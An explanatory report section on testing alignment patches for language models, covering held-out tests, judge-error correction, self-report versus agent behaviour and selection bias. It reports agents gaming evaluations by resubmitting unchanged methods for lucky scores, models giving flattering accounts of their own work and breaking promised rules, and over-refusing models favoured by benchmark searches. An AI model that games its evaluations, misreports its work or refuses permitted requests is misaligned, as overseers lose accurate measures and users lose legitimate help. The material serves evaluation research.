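With δ and ε at 5% and γ at 10 percentage points, that comes to 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples. More wordings of one question can't replace the other 119 requirements. But the guarantee covers only the collection the developer drew the requirements from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a collection that represents what the developer wants.

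Results also vary between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, finetuned small models five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. This 9-point gap, part of which came from randomness in the model's answers, is more than twice the agent's 4-point improvement in the invented example. A small patch may vary less, since these runs used more than 14,000 training examples. A developer can check by training the patch several times.

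### Held-out tests in an automated search for fixes

The best recent example of testing fixes on new situations is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten problems, such as deception, flattery and prompt injection, in small open models. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

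The agents never saw a further benchmark, the held-out test. Its cases had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, but come from a different distribution. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure. A test in which someone instructs the model to lie would not qualify, because a fix for one kind of lying might have no effect on the other. The held-out tests changed the distribution in three ways:

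| What changes | Example in the study | Possible counterpart for warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Text-adventure games the agents had not trained on | A different patient with a different reason for the question |
| Domain | A new dataset of summaries to check for unsupported claims | Another pair of drugs, if the rule covers it |
| Format | Injected instructions reach an agent through its tools | The pharmacy order |

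Keeping the mechanism fixed makes a failure easier to interpret, but the choice of mechanism limits what the test can show. If the developer's rule is "do not lie", the rule also covers lying when instructed to, so the test has to include that case.

On all ten problems, the method with the best benchmark score also improved on the held-out test. Methods that did well there generally worked on larger models too, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers on the seven problems the researchers worked on, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

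Chen and colleagues then audited the chosen methods with Petri, a program in which another model invents a scenario, talks to the patched model and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10. The methods reduced the problem in almost every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. In three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection scored 2.1 and the one for deception scored 5.7. In both cases, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the winner, so the last gains on the benchmarks brought little or no improvement in the audit.

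The number of benchmarks made a large difference. Chen and colleagues measure progress as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that a method closes, which is the numerator of the carry-over fraction. In one experiment, the agents saw scores from a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others, so the carry-over was −0.17 and 0.03. When three teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark, the average change on tests they hadn't seen was also close to zero.

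The jailbreak experiment shows again why a test should include neighboring cases, here harmless requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check because they refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. Without the check, the search would have favored models that refuse nearly everything.

The study's check for damage to general abilities was less sensitive. A method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The selected methods passed even though their instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

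In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to fix all ten problems in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These scores came from the same kind of Petri audit that the search had optimized for, so they are weaker evidence of carry-over than the held-out results.

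### Errors of automatic judges

A program can check from its records whether the pharmacy agent shipped the ibuprofen. Answers in ordinary language are harder to score, and a developer with thousands of them will usually have another language model judge them. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the real failures and passes a share c of the acceptable answers. If it flags a share p of all answers, the estimated true failure rate is

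θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with s and c estimated from human-labeled answers. If the patched model really fails 2% of the time, a judge with s = 90% and c = 95% will flag 6.7% of its answers, most of them good. If the unpatched model really fails 60% of the time, the same judge will flag 56% of its answers. An imperfect judge therefore makes a successful patch look less successful than it was.

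The amount of labeling needed is manageable. In one example with a fairly inaccurate judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labeled answers to estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points. But the labeled answers have to come from the model being tested. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one agent generally can't be applied to another. A patch may change how the model writes, in which case error rates measured before the patch may not apply after it.

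Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found signs of this problem. They finetuned a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters on 1,800 harmless instructions, then gave it harmful requests. An automatic judge flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers, up from 5.2% before finetuning. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team also read answers without knowing which model had written them. For one training run, the judge's labels showed a rise of 14.1 points on the harmful requests, while the readers' marks implied rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers also read answers blind and found no statistically clear rise.

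So the finetuning probably made the model less safe, but by less than the judge's verdicts suggested. The judge also flagged more of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, an increase of 5.5 points. Its verdicts may partly reflect a new style of answering, but nobody read those answers to check whether they were harmless.

Canesse and colleagues argue that their own judge's errors affected all the steering methods alike and so didn't change the ranking. The Korean results show that a developer can't assume this when comparing a model before and after a patch. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend also running the judge on harmless prompts and having native speakers read a sample without knowing which model wrote it. For the warfarin patch, a pharmacist could read a mix of old and new answers without knowing which were which. If the judge had learned to score answers by whether they contained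 the phrase "ask your doctor", the pharmacist would notice answers that include the phrase and still recommend ibuprofen.

### What a model reports and what an agent does

It is much cheaper to ask the assistant "Would you ship ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin?" than to build a simulated pharmacy. But the answer may reveal little about what the agent does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point to four differences between answering a question about a situation and acting in it:

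- **Input.** The question states the relevant facts. An agent has to find them among emails, files and records.
- **Output.** The question often offers a few choices. An agent has to put together a series of actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** The model answers once, while an agent keeps reacting to the results of its own actions.
- **Processing.** The software around an agent gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

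They argue that safety training has the same weakness, because much of it rewards good written answers to short prompts. They call their evidence preliminary, and some of it shows only that agents are more capable than chat models, not that the agents behave worse. But the high rates of unsafe tool calls after refusals in chat support their main point.

Their criticism also applies to part of the automated search. They count MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games in which the model picks from a list of actions, as a questionnaire. Chen and colleagues used games from it as the held-out test for power seeking and for reward hacking. Those two results are therefore less informative about agents than the prompt injection result, which came from a test where the model used tools.

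In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well models predict their own behavior. They used nine existing tests for problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. For each test, they asked the model how often it would behave a certain way under different conditions, such as giving up a correct answer on a given school subject when the user objected. The predictions had almost no correlation with the model's actual behavior (0.04).

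Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when the questions were about "capable AI agents in general", so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a group. Their estimates of harmful behavior were also 15 percentage points lower on average when the questions were about themselves. Larger models were no better at identifying what was particular to them.

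Two other studies found similar gaps. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models chose "complete and usable" as the typical state of their work in 97.9% of responses, but only 57.0% of the work observed fit that description. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised strong compliance with a rule in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Those rates are fairly low, but the promises didn't help tell the better model from the worse ones.

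A patch could widen the gap between what a model says about a hypothetical pharmacy order and what it does as an agent, because a question about the order calls for much the same text as the patched answer. To test the agent case, the developer should list warfarin among the patient's other medicines in a realistic record, give the agent a simulated ordering tool, and check whether it holds the order.

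### Using the test to choose a patch

Developers often try several patches and keep the one with the best score, which makes that score too optimistic even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose ten patches all leave a true failure rate of 38% on the two-step questions, and the developer runs 100 trials of each. By chance, the best of the ten will show a failure rate of about 30.5% on average, so its carry-over will appear to be 0.40 instead of 0.25.

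Chen and colleagues identified cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had, on its own, resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of false improvement. The developer may pick the luckiest of several candidates, may test so many times that some result is bound to be wrong, or may design later candidates in response to earlier scores. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two but not the third. The researchers had a language model propose changes to a simple classifier for 200 rounds and tested every change on the same data. With some of the selection methods they tried, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

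Their own method made no false acceptances in these runs. It told the language model whether each change was accepted but not the scores, and it required stronger evidence as the rounds went on. The final classifier was almost as good as the best from any other method. However, their method makes small real improvements harder to detect.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that a widely used benchmark loses value even when everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the methods that happen to suit it. When researchers built new versions of two heavily used image-recognition tests, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*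 (2026) adds that improvements on the old tests largely transferred to the new ones.

This evidence is reassuring about large benchmarks that many people have reused, but less so about tests of patches. Chance affects the results much more in a test with a hundred trials per case type. A developer who reads the failures and adds similar examples to the training data also gets far more information from the test than a researcher who sees only a score.

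As a simple precaution, the developer can divide the cases before training, using one part freely to compare patches and keeping the other sealed until a single patch is left. The sealed part should include some whole types of case the developer hasn't seen, such as the pharmacy order, and not just new wordings of familiar types. Chen and colleagues similarly relied on the Petri audits as the final test, treating the held-out benchmark as part of the selection because they had used it to choose among the leading methods. If the sealed cases reveal a failure and the developer changes the patch in response, those cases join the first part, and the next version needs new sealed cases.
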